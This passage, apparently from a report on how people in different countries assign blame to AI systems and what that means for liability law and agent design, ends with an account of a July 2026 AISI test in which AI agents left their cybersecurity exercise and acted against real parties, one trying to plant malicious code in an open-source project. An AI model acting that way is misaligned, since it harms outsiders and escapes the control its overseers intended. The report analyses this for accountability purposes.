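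In the story about food poisoning at a school, Japanese students held the new principal 0.87 points more responsible than American students did, on a four-point scale. This difference may not reflect blame alone. Zemba and colleagues treat "blame" and "responsibility" as synonyms, on the grounds that the accidents they study are serious and never fully justified. But a person can think the harm inexcusable and still believe that a blameless principal has a duty to answer for it. The Japanese students were also more willing to cut the principal's pay, but this doesn't show that they blamed the principal more, since accepting a pay cut can be part of the job. In 1996 Japan's health minister accepted a 20 percent cut over HIV-contaminated blood products, although the ministry's negligence happened long before the minister joined it.

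The German word *Schuld* has a different ambiguity. As Lotter (2017) explains in *Verantwortung und Schuld*, it can mean a debt, being the cause of a harm, or a blameworthy fault, and Germans can say that hail is *schuld* for damage to a road. A German who says this of an AI pilot may mean only that it caused the deaths. Kneer and Christen reduced this risk by asking about causal responsibility before moral responsibility. The average answers to the two questions differed, which suggests that participants distinguished the two ideas, but not that people in all three countries did so in the same way.

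The Chinese Notes dictionary translates *责任 (責任) zérèn* as both "responsibility" and "blame", and the word also forms part of the terms for legal and joint liability. This may be one reason participants in the robotaxi experiments gave such similar answers about causal responsibility, blame and liability. The Korean word *tat* can mean either the cause of something bad or the blame for it, according to the National Institute of Korean Language. However, the rest of a question often makes clear which meaning applies.

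Komatsu and colleagues used back-translation for the mine stories, a method that is good at catching factual mistakes but much worse at catching ambiguity. If the Japanese version had put the lone miner on the train, the mistake would have shown up in the second translator's English. But if one translator turns "blame" into *sekinin* and the other turns *sekinin* back into "blame", the two English texts match even though Japanese readers may be thinking of duty.

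Before comparing countries, researchers could run a test from *Mutual entailment between causation and responsibility* in each language and choose words that imply causation to a similar degree. In the original test, English-speaking participants read that Sally says John is "to blame" for a deleted file but adds that she doesn't mean he caused the deletion. They then decide whether Sally contradicts herself. Other versions use "responsible" or "at fault".

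### Habits in using a scale

Even when the words match, a 6 out of 7 may not mean the same thing in every country. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalysed a 45-country study that had found that experiences of love grow more intense as countries develop, up to a point, and then less intense. After they allowed for the tendency of respondents in some countries to choose the ends of the scale, the curve was weaker and no longer distinguishable from a flat line.

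The effect of response habits on a country comparison depends on which way they push the answers. *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance* describes Japanese respondents as tending to choose the middle of a scale and to answer negatively, and Americans as more inclined to agree with survey statements. In the chute experiment, Americans gave average blame of 36.5 out of 100 and Japanese participants 26.6. A preference for the middle can't explain this difference, because it would have pulled the Japanese average up towards 50, but a habit of answering negatively could. It is also uncertain which groups have which habit. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites research in which people from more collectivist backgrounds tended to give more extreme answers.

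A simple equation shows which comparisons survive:

average rating = starting point + stretch × blame people actually feel

If people in one country rate everything higher by the same amount, their ratings shift but the gap between human and machine stays the same. The gap does change if they spread their ratings more widely or narrowly. Suppose people in two countries feel the same blame, which would lead them to give a human driver 6 and a machine 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If everyone in the second country halves their distance from the midpoint of 4, their ratings become 5 and 4.5. The gap falls from 1 to 0.5, so the countries seem to differ in how much more they blame the human, even though they feel the same blame.

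Cohen's d corrects for this, because halving everyone's distance from the midpoint also halves the standard deviation. But the same gap in points gives a larger d where people's ratings are closer together. The large German effect in the war experiment could therefore mean that German participants agreed with one another more, rather than that they saw a bigger difference between the human and the AI. Researchers should report the gap in points as well.

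Some habits in answering rating scales may apply only to machines. People who find it absurd to rate a robot's blame may choose either the lowest number or the midpoint. If choosing the lowest number is more common in one country, the gap between blame ratings for humans and machines will differ there for a reason that has little to do with how much people blame robots.

Measurement invariance means that questions and scales work the same way in each country. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out the three steps researchers usually use to test it. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same idea in every country. Metric invariance also requires the scale's units to be the same size, and researchers need it to compare effects such as the gap between human and machine. Scalar invariance further requires the scale to start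 from the same point, and researchers need it to compare average levels.

Testing whether a scale worked the same way in each country requires several questions about the same judgement. Komatsu and colleagues asked only one question about the agent's blame, and Kneer and Christen asked only one about each character's moral responsibility, so neither study allows this test. The robotaxi experiments in China and South Korea included several questions and might allow it.

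A comparison that fails the invariance test can still have some value. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed data from 68 countries and regions and found that some rankings, and some links between trust and other variables, changed with the scoring method. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether invariance is necessary. It is sensible to try several plausible adjustments and check whether the result holds, as Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend for scale habits.

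Changing the response scale can also help. *The Effect of Implicit–Explicit Followership Congruence on Benevolent Leadership* surveyed Chinese family firms using a six-point scale instead of five or seven points, so that respondents had no midpoint to choose. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* asks yes-or-no questions about the components of blame. Their answers can't be skewed by a preference for the ends of a scale, but they can still be skewed by a tendency to agree with everything.

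### Who took part, and who dropped out

In the chute experiment, the Japanese participants were students who answered as part of their coursework. Their average age was 21, and 69 percent were men. The Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, and 48 percent were men. A difference between the two groups' answers could come from nationality, age, sex or being a student.

Age doesn't seem to have much effect on refusals to judge in Japan, which is reassuring for the country comparisons. In the earlier switch experiment, the Japanese participants were online workers with an average age of 46, and 16.3 percent of those who read about a robot refused to judge it. The students' rate was similar, at 18.7 percent, although the two groups read different stories.

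Kneer and Christen's samples were much closer in age, but came from a different online work platform in each country (Amazon Mechanical Turk, CrowdWorks and Clickworker). The people who sign up for these sites may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture. In the experiments with shared control of a car, switching from online workers to a representative sample within the United States changed the gap between human and machine by about 8 points out of 100.

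Researchers also change their samples when they exclude participants. The blogger experiment by Earp and colleagues used samples that were representative by age and sex, but the share of participants they excluded varied greatly between samples.

| Country | Recruited | Excluded for any reason | Failed the comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 640 | 192 (30%) | 150 (23%) |
| United States | 644 | 181 (28%) | 119 (18%) |
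| China | 667 | 64 (10%) | 38 (6%) |
| Singapore (AI versions only) | 466 | 178 (38%) | 107 (23%) |

The higher pass rate in China may reflect stricter screening by the survey panel. Participants came from Prolific in Britain and the United States and from Credamo in China, so the pass rates are not good evidence that Chinese people read more carefully. Whatever the reason, the British results cover only the 70 percent of participants who passed, compared with nearly all participants in China.

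The exclusions probably didn't create the difference between Britain and China, unless the excluded British participants would have reacted in the opposite way to the rest. Among the people who remained, using a standard chatbot raised Robin's blame by 11.4 points in Britain and lowered it by 3.1 in China, a difference of 14.5. If the excluded people would have blamed Robin equally with or without the chatbot, and exclusions were spread evenly over the versions, a rough calculation suggests that including them would shrink the British effect to 8.0, the Chinese effect to −2.8 and the difference to 10.8.

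The assumption that exclusions were spread evenly may be wrong. A story about a model trained on Robin's earlier writing is harder to follow than one about a blogger who uses the internet. If more people fail the check after reading the harder story, the remaining groups may no longer be alike, so random assignment can't guarantee a fair comparison even within one country.

### Refusals to judge a robot

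The mine experiments have a more serious form of this problem. Komatsu and colleagues excluded people who disqualified the robot from moral judgement, but only those who read about the robot could be excluded this way. People who would have disqualified it stayed in the group that read about the human repairman. The two groups therefore contain slightly different kinds of people, and the difference is larger in the United States, where 25.1 percent of the robot group was excluded, than in Japan, where 18.7 percent was.

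An analysis could instead keep everyone and count each refusal as zero blame for the robot. The robot's average would then be its average among willing participants multiplied by the share who were willing, which is about 0.75 in the United States and 0.81 in Japan. If willing participants in both countries gave the robot 40 points, the averages would be 30 and 32.5. The countries would differ by 2.5 points only because a larger share of participants refused in the United States.

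The effect would probably be larger with the real ratings, because Americans gave more blame to begin with. If each country's overall average is a rough guide, the robot's blame rating would fall by about 9 points in the United States (a quarter of 36.5) and 5 in Japan (a fifth of 26.6). The robot's lead over the human in blame would therefore shrink by about 4 points more among Americans, which is large compared with the average lead of 5.7 points across both countries and both decisions.

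Zero is an extreme assumption, because someone who thinks the designers are mainly to blame may still have given the robot 20 points. Participants moved the slider before they explained their answer, so Komatsu and colleagues should have these ratings and could report the averages both ways.

### What a gap of 0.60 can show

The small sample in Kneer and Christen's war experiment limits what it can establish about differences between countries. Replacing the human pilot with an AI lowered the moral responsibility participants assigned to the pilot by d = 1.22 among 117 Germans and by d = 0.62 among 103 Americans, a difference of 0.60.

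To see how precise this is, assume that half of the people in each country read about each pilot. The variance of d, the square of its standard error, is then roughly 4/N + d²/2N, where N is the number of people in the country:

- Germany: 4/117 + 1.22²/234 = 0.0406
- United States: 4/103 + 0.62²/206 = 0.0407

The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, 0.0813, and the standard error is its square root, 0.285. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.60 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.04 to 1.16.

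This interval just excludes zero, so the difference would normally count as significant (p is about 0.035). But the German–American difference is the largest of three, with Germany and Japan differing by 0.42 and Japan and the United States by 0.18. Picking the largest of three differences produces a "significant" result by chance more than 5 percent of the time. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by three, giving about 0.11, and widens the interval to include zero (−0.08 to 1.28). Kneer and Christen's own test of all three countries together is also not significant (p = 0.088).

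So the data establish neither a difference nor a similarity between Germans and Americans. They are compatible with no difference and with one larger than 0.89, the average effect of the AI pilot. Even if the true difference were 0.60, an experiment of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time.

The chute experiment was larger, but its null result is also imprecise. When the agent did not act, the extra blame for the robot was d = 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, a difference of 0.18. Assuming that half of the participants read about an agent who did not act, the same method gives an interval of about −0.16 to 0.52 for this difference, so the extra blame could be considerably larger in Japan.

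### Why country is a poor stand-in for culture

Even if a large experiment with perfect translations found that Germans and Americans judge an AI pilot differently, the cause might not be culture. The two countries also differ in their laws, news coverage, military history and how many people have ridden in a robotaxi.

People within one country also differ. In the story about two factories on a lake, Asian Americans and European Americans differed by 2.23 points in their ratings of the merged companies' executives, nearly two-thirds of the 3.45-point gap between American and Japanese students. The groups were tiny, so the exact fraction means little, but the Americans clearly did not share one culture. Asian Americans also tend to choose the middle of a rating scale, while African Americans and Latinos tend to choose the ends, according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*.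 An American average therefore depends partly on who is in the sample.

Comparing groups within one country avoids some of these problems. *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* compares two groups who live under the same laws, after testing whether its measures work the same way in both (measurement invariance). But immigrants aren't typical of the people in the country they left, so such studies can supplement comparisons between countries but not replace them.

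Researchers can also measure the beliefs that are thought to explain the differences between countries. Zemba and colleagues describe a study in which participants rated how far individuals and groups can "intend", "decide" or "plan". Chinese, Korean and Japanese participants rated groups as highly as individuals, whereas North Americans and Western Europeans rated individuals higher. If belief in collective agency explains why people blame a developer, people who rate groups as more capable of these things should blame the developer more in every country.

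A comparison of two countries can't show which of their many differences explains a difference in blame, however many people take part. Researchers would need about 29 countries to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a strong correlation of 0.5 between a cultural trait and blame, and those countries would have to be varied. Kneer and Christen point out that the United States, Japan and Germany are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, so even firm evidence that these three agree would be little guide to the rest of the world.

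### An adequate study

A study of two or three countries could still answer the narrower question of whether people there judge an AI agent differently. The number of people needed depends on how small a difference between countries is worth detecting in the gap between judgments of a human and an AI. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations, each version of the story needs about 31.4/δ² people in each country. The total below assumes two countries and two versions, one with a human and one with an AI.

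| Pattern difference to detect | People per version in each country | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90 | 350 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 1,400 | 5,600 |

A target of 0.25 seems reasonable. It is the average effect in the American mine experiments, so two countries would differ by that much if people in one had the tendency and people in the other lacked it completely. Comparing three countries, with a correction for the three pairs, takes about 670 people per version in each country, or 4,000 in all. If researchers have to exclude 30 percent, they would need to recruit about 5,700. If two of the countries really didn't differ, a study of this size would also have nearly a 90 percent chance of ruling out any difference larger than 0.25 between them. Adding versions with a careful and a careless developer would double the number of people needed, if researchers want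 the same precision for each.

Besides being large, the samples should consist of adults with a similar spread of age, sex and education in each country. If researchers ask everyone beforehand whether a machine can deserve blame, any exclusions will affect the human and AI versions equally. Researchers should measure each party's blame with several questions, and they could randomly assign participants to one of two translations of the key word in each language. If the country difference appears with only one translation, it probably comes from the wording.

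All participants could also rate a few stories that involve no machines, such as one about a careless cook. If Japanese participants rate both the cook and the AI lower than Americans do, and by the same amount, the difference isn't specific to AI. The researchers should also decide in advance which countries to compare, what to exclude and how small a difference must be for them to call two countries alike.

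## What the findings imply for liability law

Several countries have already passed rules about who must compensate people hurt by automated cars or other AI systems. These rules have to settle both who pays the victim and who bears the final cost, because a party that pays first can often recover the money from another, which lawyers call recourse. The law does not have to assign either role to the party the public blames.

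### Makers in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes AI developers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It defines software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove this in the usual way, showing that a defect is likely can be enough.

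The manufacturers in Matthias's examples, whose lift and robot pet learned behaviour nobody had predicted, would have little excuse under these rules. The European Parliament and Council write in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. They add that warnings can't make a defective product safe, so a manual doesn't pass responsibility to the user, and that manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. Participants in the Dutch experiment on distracted drivers took the opposite view, and some cited the manual as a reason to blame the driver.

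If the Tempe crash had happened under these rules, Uber would probably count as the manufacturer, since the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. Herzberg's own carelessness in crossing could reduce what Uber owed her family, but Vasquez's inattention would not.

Manufacturers have one defence that resembles the responsibility gap. They escape liability if they prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It is unclear how courts will apply this defence to behaviour a system has learned. If the defect is the behaviour itself, perhaps no test would have revealed it, but if it is a design that lets the system learn such behaviour, the developer could have known about it from the start.

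The directive lets countries drop this defence in some circumstances. By August 2026, Germany, Sweden and seven other countries had kept the defence in their laws or bills, while Finland's bill left it out, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a tracker of national laws by the lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025).

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

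For AI agents, the directive's most important limit is the kind of harm it covers. Death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of private data count, but financial loss or discrimination alone does not. The directive would therefore probably not help the people whose accounts the AI hacked in Carro and Lagnado's story, or the applicant an AI rejected for being a woman in the experiment by Lima and colleagues. They would have to sue under other laws, which often require proof of fault.

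A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

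The dispute has since resumed. Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) connects it to recent incidents involving AI agents, which raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back, but the Commission defended its withdrawal in October 2026 (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Even the centrist parties disagree with each other (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

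### Insurers and immune drivers in Britain

British law deals with compensation and punishment separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car on a government list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim no matter who was at fault. The insurer then recovers the money from whoever is legally liable. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025), which compares the law in eleven countries, describes this as a no-fault system centred on the insurer.

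The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers criminal liability. It introduces the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control an authorised car but isn't doing so because the car is driving itself. This person commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light. The law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, and that a licensed operator must oversee any car without a user-in-charge.

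The immunity has exceptions. If the car issues a "transition demand" for the user to take over, the user generally loses the immunity once the time allowed has passed, although a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. The drivers in the Dutch experiment were in a similar situation. The Act allows such drivers to be prosecuted, but it protects people while they have no duty to act.

The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official text of August 2024 still marks it as "prospective". Another law firm, Shoosmiths, warns in *Automated Vehicles Act* that the Act contains little detail and that the government will need to make many more regulations.

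### The "autonomous AI" defence in the United States

In the United States, federal regulators oversee vehicle safety, while liability and insurance depend mainly on state law. Someone injured by an automated car usually sues for both negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect, according to Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*.

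The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the law firm Baker Botts notes. Labour unions supported the bill and business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

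In California, a developer can't escape liability by saying that the AI made the decision. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault. For example, if a user asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and it robbed a bank, a developer who had run every reasonable test might still win by showing that nobody could have foreseen the robbery. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will be liable when everyone was careful.

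### Automated driving in Germany and Asia

The rules below cover only automated vehicles, and mostly those that need no driver.

| Country | Who is liable to the victim | What else the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The owner, without proof of fault | The manufacturer may have to share the cost |
| China (Shenzhen) | The owner or manager, if the car has no driver | The owner can recover money from the manufacturer |
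| Japan | The operator of a driverless service | The operator has to monitor its cars remotely |
| South Korea | The operator or owner, in designated zones | The operator or owner has to maintain the car and manage its safety |

The German entry follows Roussou and colleagues. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* instead describes liability as passing to the manufacturer whenever the automated system was driving. Roussou and colleagues' account fits section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act better, because it makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault. The two accounts may also disagree less than they seem to, since the manufacturer can ultimately bear the cost even if the owner or the owner's insurer pays the victim.

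China has no national liability rule specific to automated driving, and its cities have adopted different rules. Suzhou's list passengers among those who may be responsible, according to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts*. This resembles the view of the Chinese participants who held robotaxi passengers more responsible than taxi passengers, but there is no evidence that Suzhou's lawmakers were following public opinion.

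South Korea may move closer to the British system. At a forum in London in April 2026, British and Korean engineers discussed insurance that would "pay first, settle later" (*Who Is Responsible in the Era Without Drivers?*, Asia Business Daily), but the discussion did not change the law.

### One crash under three rules

A hypothetical crash shows how much the choice of rule matters. A driver who is supposed to be supervising a self-driving car is watching a video. The car fails to recognise a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking, and the pedestrian suffers losses of 1,000,000. A court finds the driver 50 percent at fault, the car's maker 40 percent and the pedestrian 10 percent.

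Under fault-sharing, each party pays its own share. The driver owes 500,000 and the maker 400,000, so the pedestrian should receive 900,000. If the driver has no money or insurance, the pedestrian gets only 400,000. Some legal systems avoid this by letting the pedestrian collect the full 900,000 from either party, who then has to pursue the other for its share.

Strict producer liability, modelled here on the EU directive, requires the pedestrian to prove that the car was defective. If the pedestrian does, the maker owes 900,000, because a court can reduce the payment for the victim's carelessness but not for the driver's. Under the directive, national law determines whether the maker can recover the driver's share.

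In an insurer-first system, the car's insurer pays the 900,000 and then recovers the maker's share. This simplifies the British rule, which would apply only if the car was legally driving itself. It assumes that the insurer pays less when victims were careless.

| Rule | Pedestrian receives | Driver pays | Maker pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-sharing | 900,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
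| Fault-sharing, driver can't pay | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Strict producer liability, before any recovery | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Strict producer liability, after recovery from the driver | 900,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Insurer-first, before recovery | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Insurer-first, after recovery from the maker | 900,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 500,000 |

If every recovery succeeds, the pedestrian receives 900,000 and the maker pays 400,000 under all three rules. The rules differ mainly in who has to prove what, who waits for the money and who bears the loss if someone can't pay. The driver would often have insurance under the other two rules too, which makes the differences even smaller.

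Differences in blame between countries would matter most where courts divide damages by share of fault. In the experiments on driverless cars, Korean participants gave the person in the car 0.79 more of the 10 responsibility points than Chinese participants did. If courts divided damages of 1,000,000 the same way, that difference would cost the person in the car an extra 79,000. It would not affect what that person pays under strict producer liability without recovery from the driver. Responsibility points aren't findings of legal fault, so this calculation shows only how sensitive each rule is to public opinion.

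### The case for following public blame

One reason for the law to follow public blame is to maintain its legitimacy, as Danaher's worry about trust in the rule of law suggests. Victims and witnesses may stop cooperating with a legal system that regularly excuses companies most people blame or harshly penalizes drivers most people would forgive.

Another reason is that the law already relies on lay judgement. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide responsibility between a driver and a company without a formula. The imagined jurors in the medical experiments had to decide what a reasonably careful doctor might have done. When a jury decides what counts as reasonable, its view forms part of the legal standard, so there may be no expert answer to compare it with.

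The EU directive also refers to the public but gives less weight to its opinions. Courts have to assess the safety that "the public at large is entitled to expect", and the European Parliament and Council call this an objective analysis. The public might expect a car to be perfect, or expect very little from a cheap one, and be wrong in both cases. A survey of what people expect could inform a judge's assessment but couldn't determine it.

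### The case against

People sometimes blame those who had no control, such as robotaxi passengers or the principal who joined the school after the food poisoning. If courts awarded damages based on these judgements, passengers would pay for crashes they could have prevented only by staying at home or travelling another way, possibly in a more dangerous car.

Participants in the robotaxi experiments gave passengers only a minor share, and they seemed to think the passengers should have foreseen the risk. Someone who favours following public opinion could cite both points in reply. But even a minor share of 1,000,000 can ruin a passenger, and it makes little sense to expect passengers to know more about a car's faults than the company that runs it.

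Basing liability on whom people blame could also discourage safer technology. Roussou and colleagues warn that even if automated cars are safer overall, juries might call their unusual failures defects, which could deter companies from developing the cars. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 crashes a year in a city, each costing 1,000,000, and that automated cars would cause only 40. The total cost would fall from 100 million to 40 million, but the maker would pay it instead of drivers and their insurers. The maker could charge more for its cars, since their owners would save on insurance. But if juries added more than 60 million in punitive damages, the maker would owe more than the human drivers' crashes had cost, and it might not bring the safer cars to market.

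This is a reason to limit extra punishment, but it doesn't excuse makers from compensating victims. The 40 crashes still injure people, and having to pay for them gives the maker a reason to reduce the number further.

Neither compensation nor deterrence requires blame. An injured pedestrian needs the money whether the driver was malicious, distracted or unlucky. To deter harm, the law has to put the cost of the harm on people who can prevent it. Uber could have kept a second employee in each test car or left Volvo's emergency braking on. Making Uber pay for crashes would have given it a reason to do so, even if the public blamed only Vasquez.

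Making the developer pay does not always improve deterrence, however, because drivers would have less reason to watch the road if the developer paid for everything. Higher insurance premiums, recovering money from careless drivers and criminal law can restore some of that incentive. How much drivers should pay depends on how well they can supervise the car, and engineering tests can measure this more directly than surveys about blame.

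Criminal convictions and punitive damages are different because they express blame as well as moving money or preventing harm, so it matters whether the defendant deserves criticism. Public blame is only evidence that the defendant deserves it, and that evidence is weakest when a company has assigned someone a duty that people can rarely perform well. If courts relied on public blame to decide who goes to prison, they would risk the scapegoating that Danaher described.

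An insurance payment may leave the public dissatisfied too, since the victim can be fully compensated without anyone admitting a mistake. An independent inquiry like the NTSB's can publish what went wrong without deciding who pays. It is unclear whether this would satisfy people who want someone punished.

### Different rules for different countries

The experiments don't justify giving Japan, Germany and the United States different liability rules. They have found few clear differences in how people in these countries judge machines specifically, and the best-known comparisons left out the developer, whose liability is the main issue. Even a well-established difference in blame wouldn't show which rule people would accept. Someone may blame a driver and still think the manufacturer should pay because it has more money and more control over the design.

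Existing laws don't follow national cultures closely either. Suzhou and Shenzhen are both in China, but only Suzhou's rules mention passengers. Finland and Sweden have taken different positions on undiscoverable defects. According to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts*, Tennessee law treats a fully engaged automated driving system as the driver if it is operating as its manufacturer specified. Other American states have their own definitions. Legal tradition, industrial policy and lobbying could each produce such differences even if people assigned blame in the same way.

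The outcome of a case can depend as much on who decides it as on where it happens. In the experiment on medical AI, people's leniency towards the doctor varied more by their profession than by their country. Replacing juries with experts might therefore change outcomes more than rewriting the rules to suit public opinion.

The case for adapting explanations and procedures is somewhat better. Japanese respondents in the surveys by Hamilton, Sanders and their colleagues preferred restorative punishments, so a public apology from a company's president might help to settle a case in Japan even if the president had no part in the decision. People in the United States might care more about a finding that identifies who made the mistake.

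This is a guess, because the surveys are almost fifty years old and none of the offenders used AI. To test it, researchers could tell people in both countries about a crash victim who received full compensation, then ask whether justice had been done. Some people would hear that the company's president apologised, others that a court identified the person at fault, and others that an insurer paid without comment.

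Some procedural changes make sense in any country. Courts can ask jurors separately who caused the harm, who was careless and how much each party should pay, since people easily conflate these questions. Courts can also hear evidence on how long a person can realistically supervise a machine that rarely requires intervention. The EU directive lets courts require evidence in an easily understandable form, which should help jurors and judges without machine learning experience.

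### AI as a legal person

Many people are willing to blame machines, which might suggest that the law should let victims sue them. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* notes that some legal scholars want to recognise automated driving systems as legal entities, with human drivers in a secondary role. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Companies have it, and it lets them own property, sign contracts and pay damages.

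An AI system can't pay damages unless someone gives it money. If the court in the example above assigned the maker's 40 percent to the car's AI system instead, the pedestrian would have a claim for 400,000 against a defendant with no assets. Lawmakers could require the maker to fund or insure the system, but then the maker would still be paying. If the fund held only 100,000, treating the AI as a legal person would save the maker 300,000 at the pedestrian's expense. California's law instead prevents developers and users from shifting liability to the AI.

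People who blame an AI, like those in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, may also blame its developer, so blaming the AI does not mean they want it to replace its developer as the defendant.

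## Designing AI agents so that responsibility can be traced

A rule like California's, which stops developers from blaming the AI, only helps an injured person if a court can find out what the developer, the deployer and the user each did. That depends partly on how companies build and run an agent: what they record, who has to approve its actions and what it tells people when something goes wrong. These choices may also affect whom the public blames, though researchers have rarely tested this directly.

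### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the people who designed and managed it, at the operator's expense.

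Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make things worse, but managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

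Elish also discusses the Tempe crash and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Such cases show that operators can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens, because Elish picked accidents that illustrate the idea. The Dutch experiment, in which people did not excuse drivers for being less able to act, is better evidence.

### Blame for the machine

People may also judge someone less harshly for a decision they delegated to a machine. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for 73. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.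 The computer picked one of the ten answers at random and paid the bonus only if it was correct.

The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, worth 4 euros. They chose an amount for each possible case without knowing what had happened. The table shows the averages.

| Average change in the decision-maker's pay, in points | Relied on own answers | Delegated | Difference |
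|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate, wrong answer | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm, wrong answer | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |
| Human delegate, correct answer | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
| Algorithm, correct answer | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |

Only the 4.43-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

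The evidence for this is weak. The researchers tested each group separately and did not report testing whether delegating helped more with an algorithm than with a person. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference between 4.43 and 0.97 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2). Delegating to the algorithm also earned people 3.22 points more after a correct answer, so participants may simply have approved of using it. Even after a wrong answer, participants gave rewards on average, so "punishment" mostly means a smaller reward.

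Another study, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), found no such protection. Its participants held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they followed an AI's advice than when they followed a human's, but punished them equally. However, these decision-makers still made the decision themselves instead of delegating it.

Some people may delegate to a machine to avoid blame, whether or not this works. In the puzzle experiment, 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could be chance. But Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. More than 80 percent cheated when they only had to give it a goal, and fewer did when they had to set rules. So a developer could discourage cheating by making users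 state explicitly what they want, which would also leave a clearer record of their request.

### Who was answerable for an incident in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran two cybersecurity exercises 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of these runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

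There are three candidates for blame:

- Mythos 5 took actions that nobody had told it to take.
- Anthropic developed the model and let AISI, as a trusted tester, switch off its usual safeguards.
- AISI was both deployer and user. It gave the model internet access on purpose, did not tell it to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

Writers named different parties. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, began its report with "An artificial intelligence agent built by Anthropic". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who read only the first would probably start with a different culprit in mind than someone who read only the second.

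AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour but says they don't fully explain it, because in some runs the agent went beyond the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. In a later post, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

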